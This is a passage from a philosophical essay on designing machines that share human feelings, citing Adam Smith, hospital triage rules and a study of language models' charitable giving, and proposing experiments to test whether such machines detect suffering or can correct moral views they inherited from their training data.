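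A sharing machine has a real advantage over the spectator machine because it depends less on what people think. If an Athenian designer had made a baby's hunger drive the machine to act, it would have tried to feed an abandoned baby even though the whole city saw nothing wrong with abandoning babies. But an Athenian designer would probably have left babies out of the machine's concern. The machine also can't judge whether its concern for the baby is good, which is the reason Shaftesbury denied virtue to a kind dog. If people approve of that concern on the machine's behalf, the concern gets its authority from them.

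Human beings also learn their sentiments from other people, so this objection is no worse for machines than for Smith's Athenian. But better engineering doesn't answer the objection, because it only changes whose sentiments the machine learns.

### What a machine could do better

A sharing machine has one clear advantage over a surgeon or a judge, because other people can look up whom it favours. If a hospital has given insured patients a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, an inspector can find those numbers and change them. She can't do this with a language model, because none of its billions of learned numbers is simply the weight it puts on strangers. She can still test the model more thoroughly than she could test a person. Raiyan ran 51,955 trials, changing a few details at a time, and none of the models retained the previous version.

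A sharing machine also need not tire. It can register the thousandth patient's distress as easily as the first patient's, and has no reason to look away as people often do. Language models don't get tired either, yet those in Raiyan's study gave an average of $3.29 when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million. They may have learned this from people whose compassion had been worn down by fatigue, in which case a machine can acquire the effects of fatigue by imitating human reactions.

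The most promising design would use feeling, or a substitute for it, as evidence of harm, and use fixed rules to protect rights. The hospital's machine could estimate how distressed each patient is and send the nurse to whoever needs her most. But its rules would forbid giving anyone a drug without consent, or moving a patient out of intensive care for someone else's comfort, however much total distress this would relieve. In the river case, a rule could protect the water Carl already has, and the machine would weigh the farmers' needs only when dividing the rest. This design resembles Smith's view that people should keep strictly to the rules of justice and let feeling guide their kindness. It also resembles Tomczak's suggestion that a decision-making AI consult moral agents within itself.

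This design largely answers the aggregation objection where somebody already has a right. It doesn't help when the farmers have just arrived at the river, because the machine then has to go back to a formula. People also have to write the rules and decide what happens when two rules conflict. A sentimentalist can accept this, since Smith traced such rules to feeling too.

### How to test the designs

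Nobody yet knows whether shared distress would add anything to good rules and information. A hospital could test this by comparing three machines with the same rules. The first would have only the rules, the second would also predict an onlooker's reactions, and the third would also share patients' distress. Each would receive a month of unsorted ward records, with nothing marked as morally important, and recommend what to do. Doctors would make the decisions, and patients would later report how much they had suffered.

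The researchers would also change details that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's name or how upset his relatives sounded, and details that should, such as his pain or his refusal of a drug. They would have to change both kinds because a machine can appear unbiased by responding to nothing, as the two models that always gave five dollars did when victims were named. If the sharing machine detected suffering that the others missed, and stopped detecting or acting on it when engineers set the coupling to zero, then sharing would be helping it respond to suffering. If the machine that predicted reactions did equally well, sharing would be unnecessary for this task.

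Authority needs a different test. Researchers could train a language model only on writing from before the abolition of slavery, leaving out everything by enslaved people and abolitionists. It would probably approve of slavery. They could then show it enslaved people's descriptions of their lives, with any arguments against slavery removed, and ask again. They would also have to show another copy equally long descriptions by slave-owners, to check that the model doesn't just agree with whatever it has last read. If only the enslaved people's accounts changed its verdict, and the change extended to other groups its training had taught it to disregard, then a spectator machine could correct some of its inherited sentiments. If it understood the accounts perfectly and still approved of slavery, someone would have to tell it which people count morally.
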